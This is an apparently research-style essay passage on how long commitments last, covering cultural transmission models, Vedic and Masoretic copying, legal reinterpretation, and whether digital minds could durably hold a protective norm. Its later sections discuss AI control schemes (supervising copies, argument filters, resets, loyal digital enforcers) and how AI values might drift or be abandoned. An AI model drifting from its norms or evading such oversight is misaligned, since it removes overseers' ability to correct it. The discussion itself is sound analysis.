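Early failures are harder to find among communes. A group that broke up after one winter may have left no record for Oved to catalogue. Bader and colleagues started from communes already in a directory in 1995, so they could not count any that had collapsed before then. They searched for missing communes through newsletters, telephone directories and letters. Their original database had 550 communes, and their analysis covers 454. The communes they could not trace were probably more likely to have dissolved, so leaving them out would make modern communes look more durable than they are. It could also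 hide an effect of religion if the untraced failures were mostly secular.

Constitutions are easier to count because governments usually publish them, so Elkins and his colleagues could include those that failed within a year. For constitutions still in force, their method treats the current age as a minimum lifespan, instead of leaving them out or assuming that they have just ended.

The best-known trusts have the opposite bias. People know about Girard and Barnes because somebody went to court to change their terms. A trust that has paid for the same almshouse for four hundred years without a lawsuit gets little attention, so donors' conditions may last longer than the famous cases suggest. But the famous cases also leave out trusts that ran out of money or drifted from their purpose without anyone suing.

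## How people have made imperfect copying reliable

If each generation passed on half of a commitment, as religious families in Britain do, a tenth of one percent would be left after ten generations. Yet Brahmins in India still recite the hymns of the Rigveda, which poets composed about three thousand years ago, roughly a hundred generations. A commitment would need a 99.3% chance of surviving each generation to have an even chance of surviving a hundred. That is slightly higher than the 99% that Pew found for Hindu identity in India, and reciting a thousand hymns correctly is much harder than continuing to identify as Hindu.

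No individual learner copies that well, so something must correct the mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much of the correction comes from other people and how much from the learner's own mind.

### Learning from several people at once

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), adapted the mathematics of genes and epidemics to beliefs and customs. People get genes only from their two parents but can learn from anyone, so the book distinguishes vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from other older people, such as teachers) and horizontal transmission (between people of the same age). In 1986, Cavalli-Sforza and the anthropologist Barry Hewlett reported that the Aka, who forage in the forests of central Africa, had learned about 80% of fifty skills from their parents.

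Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza also argued that how fast customs change depends on how many people teach each learner. One teacher who instructs a whole village can change what everybody does within a generation. When many elders teach each child the same thing, customs change very slowly, because most of the elders have to accept a new custom first. Slow change also protects bad customs. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (2024) notes that learning from people other than one's parents can keep harmful traits going.

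In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson asked whom people choose to copy. *Conformity in mate choice* credits them with defining learners with a conformist bias as those who adopt the majority's behaviour more often than they would by copying someone at random. If 70% of a village plants by the moon, a child who copies a random villager has a 70% chance of doing the same, and a conformist child has a higher chance. Learners with a prestige bias prefer to copy people others admire.

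Henrich and Boyd (2002) argue in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that a population can preserve a tradition accurately even when its members copy badly. They were replying to critics who doubted that copying could explain lasting traditions. The critics reasoned that if people misunderstand one another as often as they seem to, errors should accumulate until nothing of the original is left.

Suppose a girl learns a rule by watching five elders, and each elder independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If she copies one elder, she goes wrong 10% of the time. If she follows the majority, she goes wrong only when at least three of the five do:

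10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%.

Watching five people instead of one has made her almost twelve times more reliable, although no elder has become any better.

Henrich and Boyd apply the same idea over many generations. Let q be the share of elders who hold the rule and u the chance that a learner misreads any one of them. The chance that a given elder appears to hold the rule is

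p = q(1 - u) + (1 - q)u.

When learners follow the majority of the elders they watch, the share of the next generation that holds a value is the chance that more than half of those elders appear to hold it. In one example, learners misread each elder 20% of the time but follow the majority of ten, and the error for the whole population is only about 2%.

The gain from following the majority of several elders, instead of copying one, grows over time. Suppose everyone holds a rule at first and learners misread an elder 10% of the time. If each learner copies one elder, only 55% still hold the rule after ten generations, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If each learner follows the majority of five elders, the share falls to about 99% and stays there.

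But following the majority preserves whatever is already common, including mistakes. If only 30% of elders in the same example hold the rule, 22% of the next generation will hold it, and 13% of the generation after that. A community that has mostly lost a commitment therefore can't recover it by following the majority.

The elders' mistakes also have to be independent. Suppose half of each elder's 10% risk of error comes from a teacher all five shared, who may have taught them all wrongly. The learner's risk of error then rises from 0.86% to about 5%. Five copies of one digital mind would be an extreme case of this, because they start out with identical mistakes.

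How closely people follow majorities in practice is uncertain. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of experiments, people in laboratory groups conform, but not all of them, and less than would earn them the most. Outside the laboratory, researchers have often inferred conformity from S-shaped curves in how customs spread. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016) argues that this inference requires first ruling out other patterns, such as learners copying elders or experts more than other people. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) predicts that groups stay different because their members reinforce norms. The Amish practice of shunning members who leave after baptism would fit that explanation.

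Following the majority can also mislead people in a small group. In a model from *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025), conformity helps in a mixed population only if people learn from others like themselves, because members of a minority otherwise mostly see customs that don't suit them. Separate schools would let Amish and ultra-Orthodox children follow a majority from their own group.

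### Copying the best

Prestige works differently, because learners try to copy the best person and not the commonest behaviour. Henrich and Boyd model a skill, such as making arrows, in which all learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their attempts vary, with a spread β, so a few do better than the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

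-α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill holds steady or improves if the group has enough learners. If learners' typical shortfall in copying is five times the spread in their results, a group needs about 83 learners to avoid losing the skill. Henrich used this model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their technology after their population shrank. Some archaeologists dispute that population size explains such losses.

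The method has a weakness when people are copying a commitment. It is easy to see whose arrows fly straight but hard to see who keeps a promise most faithfully, and if an admired person has abandoned the promise, many others may follow. In the review of experiments, people followed prestige only when it was a reliable sign of success and they couldn't see success directly.

### Traditions rebuilt at each step

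The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that these theories assume replication and "consider alterations in transmission as accidents" (*Explaining Culture*, 1996, quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). In his view, a learner sees or hears what somebody does and uses what she already knows to build her own idea of it. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) therefore distinguishes preservative processes, which keep what a learner received, from constructive ones, which produce something new.

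Sperber illustrated the difference with two drawings in a 2000 paper. If people in a line each copy the previous person's drawing of a meaningless scribble, small errors accumulate and the last drawing may look nothing like the first. If the drawing is a five-pointed star, a wobbly line in one copy disappears in the next, because the copier recognizes a star and draws the shape they already know instead of copying the exact marks.

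Sperber uses the term "attractors" for the forms that people's versions converge on. *What are cultural attractors?* (2017) separates the causes of attraction into how people reconstruct what they learn, what motivates them, and the environment they live in. A story might become simpler because simple stories are easier to remember, or gain a happy ending because listeners prefer one. Sperber's group began with patterns of belief that recur across societies, such as how people reason about plants and animals. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) says they attributed these patterns to a mental structure that all humans share.

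*Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (2016) points out that people who reconstruct a legend can reproduce it very faithfully if it fits their biases. The same processes can change a tradition drastically if what the learner starts from fits those biases badly. There would then be no general explanation for why traditions last, and each one would need its own.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Henrich and Boyd note that most sharecropping contracts in Illinois give the landowner either half or two thirds of the crop, perhaps because simple ratios are easy to remember. They simulated 200 people whose ideas about a fair share could lie anywhere between two attractors. At each step, learners moved halfway towards the nearer attractor, and people with higher values were slightly more likely to be copied. Everyone soon clustered at the two attractors. After that, the slight preference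 in whom people copied determined which attractor prevailed.

The accounts differ about what a commitment needs to last. If commitments last mainly through conformity, even an arbitrary rule can survive once nearly everyone holds it. If they last mainly through attraction, the rule has to suit the minds that learn it. A large majority of digital minds would probably hold the protective norm at first, but nobody knows what those minds would find natural.

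### Passing stories and skills along a line of people

Psychologists test these ideas with transmission chains, in which one person learns something and passes it to the next. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett gave Cambridge students a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" to read and reproduce from memory. Each student's version became the next student's text. The story got shorter, lost many of its supernatural details and gained more familiar ones, such as boats instead of canoes.

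In *Iterated learning*, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) found that people's expectations had a stronger influence. Volunteers learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and their answers became the training examples for the next person. Some chains started with a rising line, others with a falling line, a curve or random points. By the ninth person, nearly all the chains had arrived at a straight line, usually a rising one. The final answers reflected people's expectations and almost nothing of what the first person had learned. A community could lose a commitment in the same way, even if each member tried honestly to learn it.

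Experiments with transmission chains also support the claim that several teachers help. In *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2012) had people in some chains receive a story twice from one predecessor. In other chains, each person received it once from each of two predecessors, whose versions might differ. Chains with two predecessors retained more of the story, whether people wrote it down or told it aloud. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) found something similar with skills in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*. Groups in which newcomers could learn to edit an image from five people in the previous generation improved over ten generations, while groups in which each newcomer had only one teacher did much worse.

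These results show that people both copy and reconstruct, but *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes* (2021) describes an open debate about which process matters more. The chains are also short, and most volunteers have no stake in what they pass on. A father who teaches his daughter a prayer wants her to get it right and can correct her for years, so the chains probably overstate how much people lose when they care about what they teach.

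### Antisemitism in German towns

Historical records cover much longer periods. Voigtländer and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, asked whether hatred of Jews had persisted in particular German towns from the Black Death to the Nazi period. When plague arrived in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning wells, and townspeople murdered Jews in pogroms in 218 of the 299 towns with a documented Jewish community and clear records.

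The economists compared these towns with others in the 1920s and 1930s, using data on more than 1,400 towns and cities. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times more likely in towns that had burned their Jews during the plague. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928, when antisemitism was still central to its campaign, was 1.5 times higher there. These towns also deported more of their Jews after 1933 and sent more letters to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic newspaper.

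The persistence is surprising because Jews had largely disappeared from Germany after the fifteenth century and returned in numbers only centuries later. People in between must have learned the attitude without knowing any Jews. Voigtländer and Voth mention passion plays that blamed Jews for killing Christ, and obscene carvings of Jews on churches. People rarely moved or married outside their town, so most children would have learned from local people. The study found no persistence where outsiders mattered more, in the Hanseatic League (a network of trading cities) and in towns that had grown fast since the Middle Ages.

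The difference between the towns was large in relative terms but small in absolute ones. Only 37 communities in the study had a major attack on Jews in the 1920s. Even if all 37 had also had a plague pogrom, at least 83% of the pogrom towns would have had no such attack. Fidelity, measured as before by a - b, was therefore at most 0.17. A plague pogrom is also an uncertain sign of local opinion. In a town without one, residents may have been less hostile, or the authorities may have managed to protect the Jews, as several tried to do.

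### Whether neighbouring towns prove anything

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this type, mainly because places near each other tend to be alike. Two neighbouring towns with similar histories and similar voters are not really two separate pieces of evidence, so standard statistics that treat them as separate overstate how certain a result is. Kelly explains this objection for general readers in *The standard errors of persistence*. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he checked 25 studies from leading journals against simple geographical trends, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

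In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) used invented data to demonstrate the problem. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" number. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but neighbouring towns had similar numbers in each set. With ordinary statistics, 38% of the simulations showed a statistically significant link, when only about 5% should have.

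They then reanalysed 30 published studies with a method that allows for such resemblance. Only two still had an effect significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. For the plague pogroms, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) rose from 0.012 to 0.07. The study is still among the four that held up best, but its evidence is much weaker than it first seemed. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result doesn't mean there is no effect.

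Voigtländer and Voth had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing pairs of towns only a few kilometres apart, which removes most regional differences. In his survey of the field, *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, Voth accepts that some researchers misattribute effects or try analyses until one looks significant, but he concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should study when it breaks down. Timothy Guinnane and Philip Hoffman alleged econometric and historical errors in Voigtländer and Voth's work, which Voth disputes in his *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*. Joseph Francis challenged the historical data by using language models to reclassify the sources. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) answer that most results stay significant with his data, and that their comparisons of nearby towns barely change although he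 altered about 8% of the classifications.

The study remains reasonable but not conclusive evidence that an attitude can last for about twenty generations in a stable community. Because it compares towns, we can't tell from it how many families passed the attitude on.

### Reciters who check themselves

Some communities try to preserve exact words and have developed methods for catching mistakes. Vedic students learn the Rigveda's 1,028 Sanskrit hymns by ear from a teacher. In continuous Sanskrit, the sound at the end of a word often changes to suit the next word, which can disguise a slip. Students therefore also learn the words separately and then in set patterns. If the numbers stand for successive words in a line, the main patterns are:

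| Pattern | Order of the words |
|---|---|
| *Pada* | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
| *Krama* | 1 2 / 2 3 / 3 4 |
| *Jata* | 1 2 2 1 1 2 / 2 3 3 2 2 3 |
| *Ghana* | 1 2 2 1 1 2 3 3 2 1 1 2 3 / 2 3 3 2 2 3 4 4 3 2 2 3 4 |

In the *ghana* pattern, the reciter says a word in the middle of a line thirteen times. If he has lost or swapped a word, he will stumble or contradict himself in at least one of these repetitions, and his teacher or fellow students can hear it. Reversing the word order also makes the line meaningless, so he can't fill a gap with a word just because it makes sense. The patterns so suppress the reconstruction that altered Bartlett's story.

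The method worked very well. The oldest known manuscripts date from some two thousand years after the hymns, yet reciters from distant parts of India agree almost completely on the text. The Sanskrit scholar Michael Witzel has compared the result to a tape recording. But the patterns could preserve only the text that reciters had when they adopted them. In many lines the metre needs an extra syllable that today's pronunciation lacks, so some sounds had evidently changed before then. Survivorship bias also affects this evidence. Patanjali, a grammarian of the second century BC, counted 21 schools of Rigveda reciters, and nearly all of today's reciters follow the version of one school.

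### Scribes who count letters

Jewish scribes protected their written text with rules and counts. The Masoretes, scholars of about the sixth to tenth centuries AD, added vowel signs to the Hebrew Bible. In the margins they listed unusual spellings and how often each occurred, and they recorded the number of verses in each book. By tradition, the Torah, the first five books, has 304,805 letters. Scribes can count the letters to detect a copy that has gained or lost one, much as computers detect a damaged file, but not a copy that has gained one letter and lost another. A Torah scroll with even one wrong letter is unfit for reading in a synagogue until a scribe corrects it.

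Torah scrolls used in Yemen differ from those in most other Jewish communities by only nine letters, or about one in 34,000. The text was less uniform before the Masoretes. The Great Isaiah Scroll, found near the Dead Sea, is about a thousand years older than the oldest complete Hebrew Bibles and differs from them in more than 2,600 places, mostly in spelling. Other scrolls found nearby are much closer to the later text. According to the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic discussions, early scribes said the middle letter of the Torah was in Leviticus 11:42. In today's text, the middle comes almost 5,000 letters earlier. Either the scribes' text differed or nobody meant the claim as a literal count.

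Copyists without such checks made far more mistakes. In 1965 the New Testament scholar Ernest Colwell examined three early Greek papyri and counted singular readings, which appear in no other important manuscript and so probably come from the scribe. He found 482 in Papyrus 66, which contains most of the Gospel of John. That is at least three per hundred words, though the scribe corrected many of them. Papyrus 75, which contains much of Luke and John, has 257, or roughly one per hundred words. If a scribe averaged one uncorrected error per hundred words, only about 37% of hundred-word passages would survive a single copying intact.

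Colwell also noticed that the scribes made different kinds of mistakes. About 40% of the singular readings in Papyrus 66 make no sense, compared with a quarter in Papyrus 75 and less than a tenth in Papyrus 45. He concluded that the scribe of Papyrus 75 copied letter by letter, while the scribe of Papyrus 45 read whole phrases and wrote down their meaning. This second scribe was reconstructing the text, as Sperber's theory would predict, and his mistakes are harder to notice because they read smoothly.

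Modern clerks make fewer mistakes, but checking each other's work doesn't catch them all. Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled studies of data entry in clinical research and found errors in 0.29% of entries when one person typed the data and 0.14% when two people typed it separately and compared the results. If the typists' mistakes had been independent, they would rarely have matched, and the comparison should have caught nearly all of them. Perhaps both typists misread the same bad handwriting, or the comparison itself introduced mistakes.

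Editors of ancient texts face the same problem when manuscripts disagree. They work out which manuscripts descend from which others, then compare the separate families. The most common reading isn't a reliable guide, because fifty manuscripts copied from one faulty original will all repeat its fault. A reading that several independent families share is more likely to be old.

### When the words stay and the meaning moves

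Perfect copying preserves words but not necessarily their meaning. More than two thousand years ago, Vedic reciters already no longer understood parts of the hymns. The scholar Yaska, who tried to explain the difficult words at that time, reported that a man named Kautsa thought the hymns had no meaning.

When a commitment is written down, a change in what people think it requires matters more than an obscure phrase. The Bible forbids Israelites to charge each other interest, and in the Gospel of Luke Jesus tells his followers to lend while expecting nothing in return. Medieval theologians concluded that charging anything for the loan itself was the sin of usury, however low the rate. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied communion and Christian burial to notorious usurers.

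Theologians gradually allowed more reasons for a lender to receive more than he had lent, as John Noonan describes in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957). A lender could ask for compensation if the loan caused him a loss, and later for profit he missed by lending. In 1745, Pope Benedict XIV still condemned profit from the loan itself, but he accepted that separate grounds could justify a payment. By the 1830s, Vatican officials were telling priests not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate. Catholics who condemn usury today usually mean exorbitant interest.

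Defenders of the change say the principle stayed the same while the economy changed. Almost anyone can now invest money, so almost every lender gives up a profit by lending. We can test this by asking whether the old holders of the principle would accept the change if they knew everything the new ones know. Thomas Aquinas knew in the thirteenth century that merchants made profits. He let lenders be compensated for losses but not for lost profits, because a lender can't sell what he does not yet have. A description of modern banking might not have changed his mind, so by his standard the meaning probably drifted.

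Judges do something similar with constitutions. The United States Constitution forbids states to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", largely because states had passed laws to relieve debtors in the 1780s. In 1933, during the Depression, Minnesota let homeowners postpone foreclosure on their mortgages. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), reasoning that the state could protect its people in an emergency. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that a clause can't mean one thing at one time and the opposite at another. The clause's wording hasn't changed since 1788, so a historian who looked only for amendments would miss this dispute over its meaning.

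Reinterpretation can also bring practice closer to a principle. The Fourteenth Amendment has promised everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under those words in 1896 and rejected segregated public schools under them in 1954. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such clauses state abstract principles, which judges must apply as well as they can, even where the drafters would have applied them differently. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that judges should keep to the meaning the words had for the public when they were adopted, since judges could otherwise put their own values into the text. Dworkin's reading makes it harder to call a new application drift, but it gives judges more room to mistake their own opinions for the drafters' principle.

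The protective norm has the same weakness as the contracts clause, because digital minds could decide in a crisis that "a secure share" allowed them to suspend payment. Its drafters could reduce this risk by recording worked cases with the rule, as the Masoretes recorded counts with the text. A court that wanted to reinterpret the rule would then have to explain away the cases too.

### The Hippocratic Oath

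The Hippocratic Oath has kept its name while its words have changed. The ancient Greek version, which tradition wrongly credits to Hippocrates, begins by calling on Apollo and other gods. The doctor swears to treat his teacher like a parent, work for the benefit of the sick and keep their secrets. He also swears never to give a deadly drug or a pessary to cause abortion, never to use the knife, and never to have sex with people in the houses he visits. The historian Ludwig Edelstein argued in 1943 that the oath came from a small philosophical sect and that most Greek doctors would have rejected several of its rules.

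In 1928 only a small minority of American medical schools had students swear an oath, but by 1993 nearly all did. That year, Robert Orr and colleagues surveyed schools in the United States and Canada, 150 of which replied, and examined what their oaths promised.

| Content of the oath | Share of schools' oaths, 1993 |
|---|---|
| Commitment to patients | 100% |
| Accountability for one's actions | 43% |
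| Ban on euthanasia | 14% |
| Appeal to a god | 11% |
| Ban on abortion | 8% |
| Ban on sexual contact with patients | 3% |

New doctors still swear an oath of some sort, and by that measure the Hippocratic Oath is one of the most successful traditions in medicine. But most of the specific rules that Greek doctors promised to follow have gone. The clause on patients' welfare survived everywhere, perhaps because modern students already expect a doctor to promise it.

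A clause can disappear from an oath while doctors keep the rule. Hardly any of the oaths mention sex with patients, but professional codes forbid it, and doctors who break the rule can lose their licences. Dropping the clause on abortion, by contrast, reflected a change in what the profession believed, since many doctors now perform abortions or regard them as acceptable.

Newer oaths have changed as well. The World Medical Association wrote the Declaration of Geneva in 1948 as a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath, partly in response to the crimes of Nazi doctors. In the original text, doctors promised the utmost respect for human life "from the time of conception". The association changed this to "from its beginning" in 1983 and removed the phrase entirely in 2005.

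## What exact digital copying removes

A scribe can copy a Torah scroll without a mistake, but readers still have to work out what the words mean. An exact copy of a digital mind includes both the words and the mind's understanding of them, because a computer stores both as data.

### Eight causes of human loss

The table marks what happens to each main cause of human loss when a bit-for-bit copy takes over from its original.

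| Cause of loss in people | After exact copying | What remains of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Removed | The operator may retire the mind and train a new edition |
| Relearning in childhood | Removed | A trained successor still has to learn |
| Misperceiving the parent | Removed | The original may have misunderstood the norm's authors |
| Mixing two parents' values | Removed | Developers can merge two models into one |
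| Ageing | Reduced | Long experience can change a mind that never grows old |
| Hunger and bodily need | Reduced | Minds need electricity and hardware |
| Social pressure | Untouched | Other minds can press a copy to conform |
| New information and arguments | Untouched | A working mind has to keep learning |

In families, relearning causes the most loss. British parents passed on only about half of their religion, and most of the loss came as their children grew up. A copy doesn't have to learn its original's values again, so it keeps all of them at the moment of copying. Copying also removes misperception. About 30% of the American children surveyed in 1988 were wrong about their mother's party, but a copy starts with the same views as its original, so it can't be wrong about them. Copying removes the mixing of two parents' values too, because a copy has only one parent. A British child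 with one religious parent was about half as likely to be religious as a child with two. Developers could bring the mixing back by averaging the numbers that make up two different models.

Ageing is harder to classify. The panel studies found that people's values change most before about 40, but they can't separate the effects of the ageing body from those of jobs, marriages and children. Copying removes the body, but an instance that runs for decades of subjective time will still have a career of sorts. *Weak point in "most important century"* is an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether societies could become permanently stable. He expects digital people to need so little that they could avoid shortages for billions of years. Even so, a mind that wants to keep running could give up a norm when somebody threatens to cut off its power.

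Copying does nothing about social pressure or new arguments, which reach a copy as soon as it starts work. With a retention rate r at each handover and a yearly loss rate λ between handovers, the share left after n handovers and t years is

r^n × e^(-λt).

Exact copying sets r, the share of commitment that survives each handover, to 1, but it doesn't change λ, the yearly rate at which holders leave. For illustration, let r be the 85% of Amish children who join the church and λ the 0.3% of members who leave Catholic religious orders each year, though the two figures come from different communities. After 300 years and ten handovers, about 8% of the original commitment would remain. With exact copying, about 41% would remain, and the number of holders would still halve every 231 years.

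### The argument for lasting stability

The case that digital minds could preserve values far better than people do begins with storage. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, for instance when a cosmic ray hits one. In reply to a reader, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, so an unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. He then supposed that the computer stores several copies of each bit and, once a day, resets all of them to the majority value.

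With three copies of each bit, the majority goes wrong only if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² = 6.75 × 10⁻²².

That still leaves a million or more wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day:

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³².

The whole petabyte then has a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single error. Finnveden added five separate sites to guard against earthquakes and careless staff. Each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and can restore it from the others within a day. The probability that at least one site is intact at every moment of the billion years is about 99.96%. This requires 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte preserved, which would be a heavy burden if applied to everything a civilization computes but trivial for a few stored minds.

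Simply repeating data is an inefficient way to protect it from errors. *AGI and Lock-in* points instead to error-correcting codes, which encode a long message using slightly more data than it needs, so that a computer can recover the original from a damaged version. For long enough messages, a small constant proportion of extra data can make the chance of error arbitrarily low. A computer can also protect calculations by doing each step on several pieces of hardware and carrying forward the most common result. The hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

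All these methods need discrete data. A bit can only be 0 or 1, so a machine that reads a slightly weak 1 can restore it to full strength, much as people who copied a wobbly star drew a proper one. This correction doesn't work for a quantity that can take any value. If 0.5731 slips to 0.5732, nothing shows that the new number is wrong, and further slips add to the first. Nearly all current AI systems use discrete numbers, and a digital computer can imitate a continuous process as closely as its users want.

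The errors also have to be independent. Finnveden could multiply the small probabilities together only because one flipped bit makes no other flip more likely. If a faulty update wrote the same wrong values to every copy at every site once in 10,000 years, this would happen about 100,000 times in a billion years, and extra copies would not help. People can defend against such events by noticing them, as they would notice a dropped computer or a crashed network. A change to one value that matters once a century is harder to notice, but accidents rarely make such a change everywhere at once.

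The next step is to store a mind from the time the norm was adopted, as a judge that its keepers can restart for hard cases. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if nobody can emulate a human brain by then, the judge could be an AI that has spent a long time discussing edge cases with the norm's founders. The minds that do the everyday work would need only a fair idea of what the judge would say and the intention to follow it, which are both easier to test than agreement with a complicated set of values. A single judge would be a single point of failure, so there might have to be several, who settle their differences before anyone acts on their answer.

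In the last step of their argument, the three authors list four reasons past governments lost power: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. Digital minds loyal to a government could do the work of soldiers and police who might otherwise change sides. Its leaders would not have to die. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and once every major technology existed, no new one could upset it. Since each cause could be absent in future, the fall of past governments is weak evidence that stability is impossible.

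But when several causes act at once, their yearly rates roughly add, so removing one may achieve little. Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. If no Benedictine abbey had ever failed internally or closed voluntarily, outside forces alone would still have given the abbeys a half-life of about 610 years, compared with the actual 385. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause that technology seems least likely to remove, although one power might win outright, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. The argument is therefore a good reason not to apply historical rates to digital minds unchanged, but it doesn't supply a new rate.

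### Whether values can stand apart from the rest of a mind

*AGI and Lock-in* states its main limit. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a correctly run program can still change a mind. A digital mind that manages a mine has to learn about rocks, prices and the people who live nearby. If its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, what it learns may shift them.

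Concepts are a particular difficulty. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, and the agent has to give it one before it can make plans. Suppose the old goal U assigns a score to each state of the world as the old model describes it. The agent then needs a translation T from new descriptions into old ones, so that it can score a new state s as

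U(T(s)).

Several translations may give the same answer in every case the agent has met and different answers in the next one. A digital mind might learn to respect the property of living humans when everyone is clearly either alive or dead. Later, hospitals learn to preserve a dying patient's brain for possible revival. Under one translation the patient counts as living and the mind leaves her house alone, while under another she counts as dead and digital minds may take it. Both translations fit everything the mind was taught, and no stored bit has changed. The problem could extend beyond borderline cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models of the world, which can look less real than atoms. If a mind came to describe the world entirely in terms of particles, nothing in its description would correspond to property.

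One response is to build minds whose goals sit in a separate component, such as an explicit formula that scores outcomes. Learning would then change the mind's beliefs but not the formula. An operator could preserve the mind's values by protecting one file, and would have little need for judges and supervisors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this may be possible, although human minds don't seem to work that way. Current language models don't either, as far as anyone can tell, because training stores their knowledge and dispositions in the same set of numbers.

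Even storing the goal in a separate file would not, in my view, fully prevent drift. A formula that protects "human property" depends on the rest of the mind to recognise humans and property, so its effect changes when those concepts change. The designers could store fixed concepts along with the formula, but fixed concepts fit a changing world badly, as the preserved patient shows. A stored judge avoids some of this by keeping the goal, the concepts and the ability to think about new cases together, but it still has to learn about each new case, and what it learns could change it.

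*AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes precautions for minds that might drift. Copies that have learned less would supervise those that have learned more. If some argument regularly led experienced minds to conclusions that fresh copies rejected, the institution could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everyone away from it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. The argument filter is the weakest of these precautions, because its designers may themselves be vulnerable to the misleading arguments it has to recognise. Stopping philosophy would also slow technology, since using inventions such as brain preservation raises philosophical questions.

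Resetting is simpler. An operator who copies the latest instance each time passes on whatever changes that instance has picked up, like a scribe who copies the newest scroll. An operator who always copies the stored original limits the loss to what can happen in one run, the period between an instance's start and its reset. At the earlier loss rate of 0.3% a year, an instance that is reset after each subjective year has a 99.7% chance of still holding the norm at the end of any run, and the next run starts again at 100%. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year lasts about nine hours, so the operator would reset the instance that often. Each reset erases skills as well as drift, so resetting suits short, repetitive jobs better than long research. It would also raise serious ethical problems if the minds were conscious, as the three authors acknowledge.

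### Drift within a run

Language models offer some evidence on how much a mind can change between resets. An ordinary model's stored numbers stay fixed after training. Only the context changes, which is the text of the conversation or task so far that the model reads before each reply. Every new conversation starts from the same stored model, so change within a conversation is a rough present-day version of what might happen to an exact copy at work.

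In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) ran 3,895 simulated conversations among 1,238 personas. They based each persona on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and gave it that person's position on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression. Pairs of personas then debated topics such as retirement age or water limits for farmers. Each persona had about six conversations and kept a summary of each, including whether it meant to revise its values. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values the personas expressed.

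| Model playing the personas | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later | The same two figures without demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71.0% and 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% and 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% and 8.5% |

These figures use the study's strict test, which requires a clear lean towards the assigned values. Under a looser test that accepts balanced views, drift was between 0.8% and 2.4%. The last column comes from a smaller trial of 82 personas that had only a value profile, with no age, job or country. Drift of 3.7% in that trial is three personas and 8.5% is seven, so the apparent rise may be due to chance.

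The low drift rates are weaker evidence of stability than they look. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a change in the last conversation would barely affect the result. The judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The bigger problem is that a prompt assigned the personas their values, and more than half of the personas failed to express them even at the start. A model that abandons its assigned profile in the first conversation and argues from its usual outlook in all six will count as having no drift.

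The results fit that explanation. Only 10.3% of the assigned profiles had traditional, survival-minded values, but by the end 18.4% of personas had them with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma. Few personas drifted, so most of this shift must have been there from the start. The study is mildly encouraging in that the protective norm would come from training, which makes it more like a model's usual outlook than an assigned persona. It also suggests that a norm added by instruction might never take hold if the model's training leans the other way.

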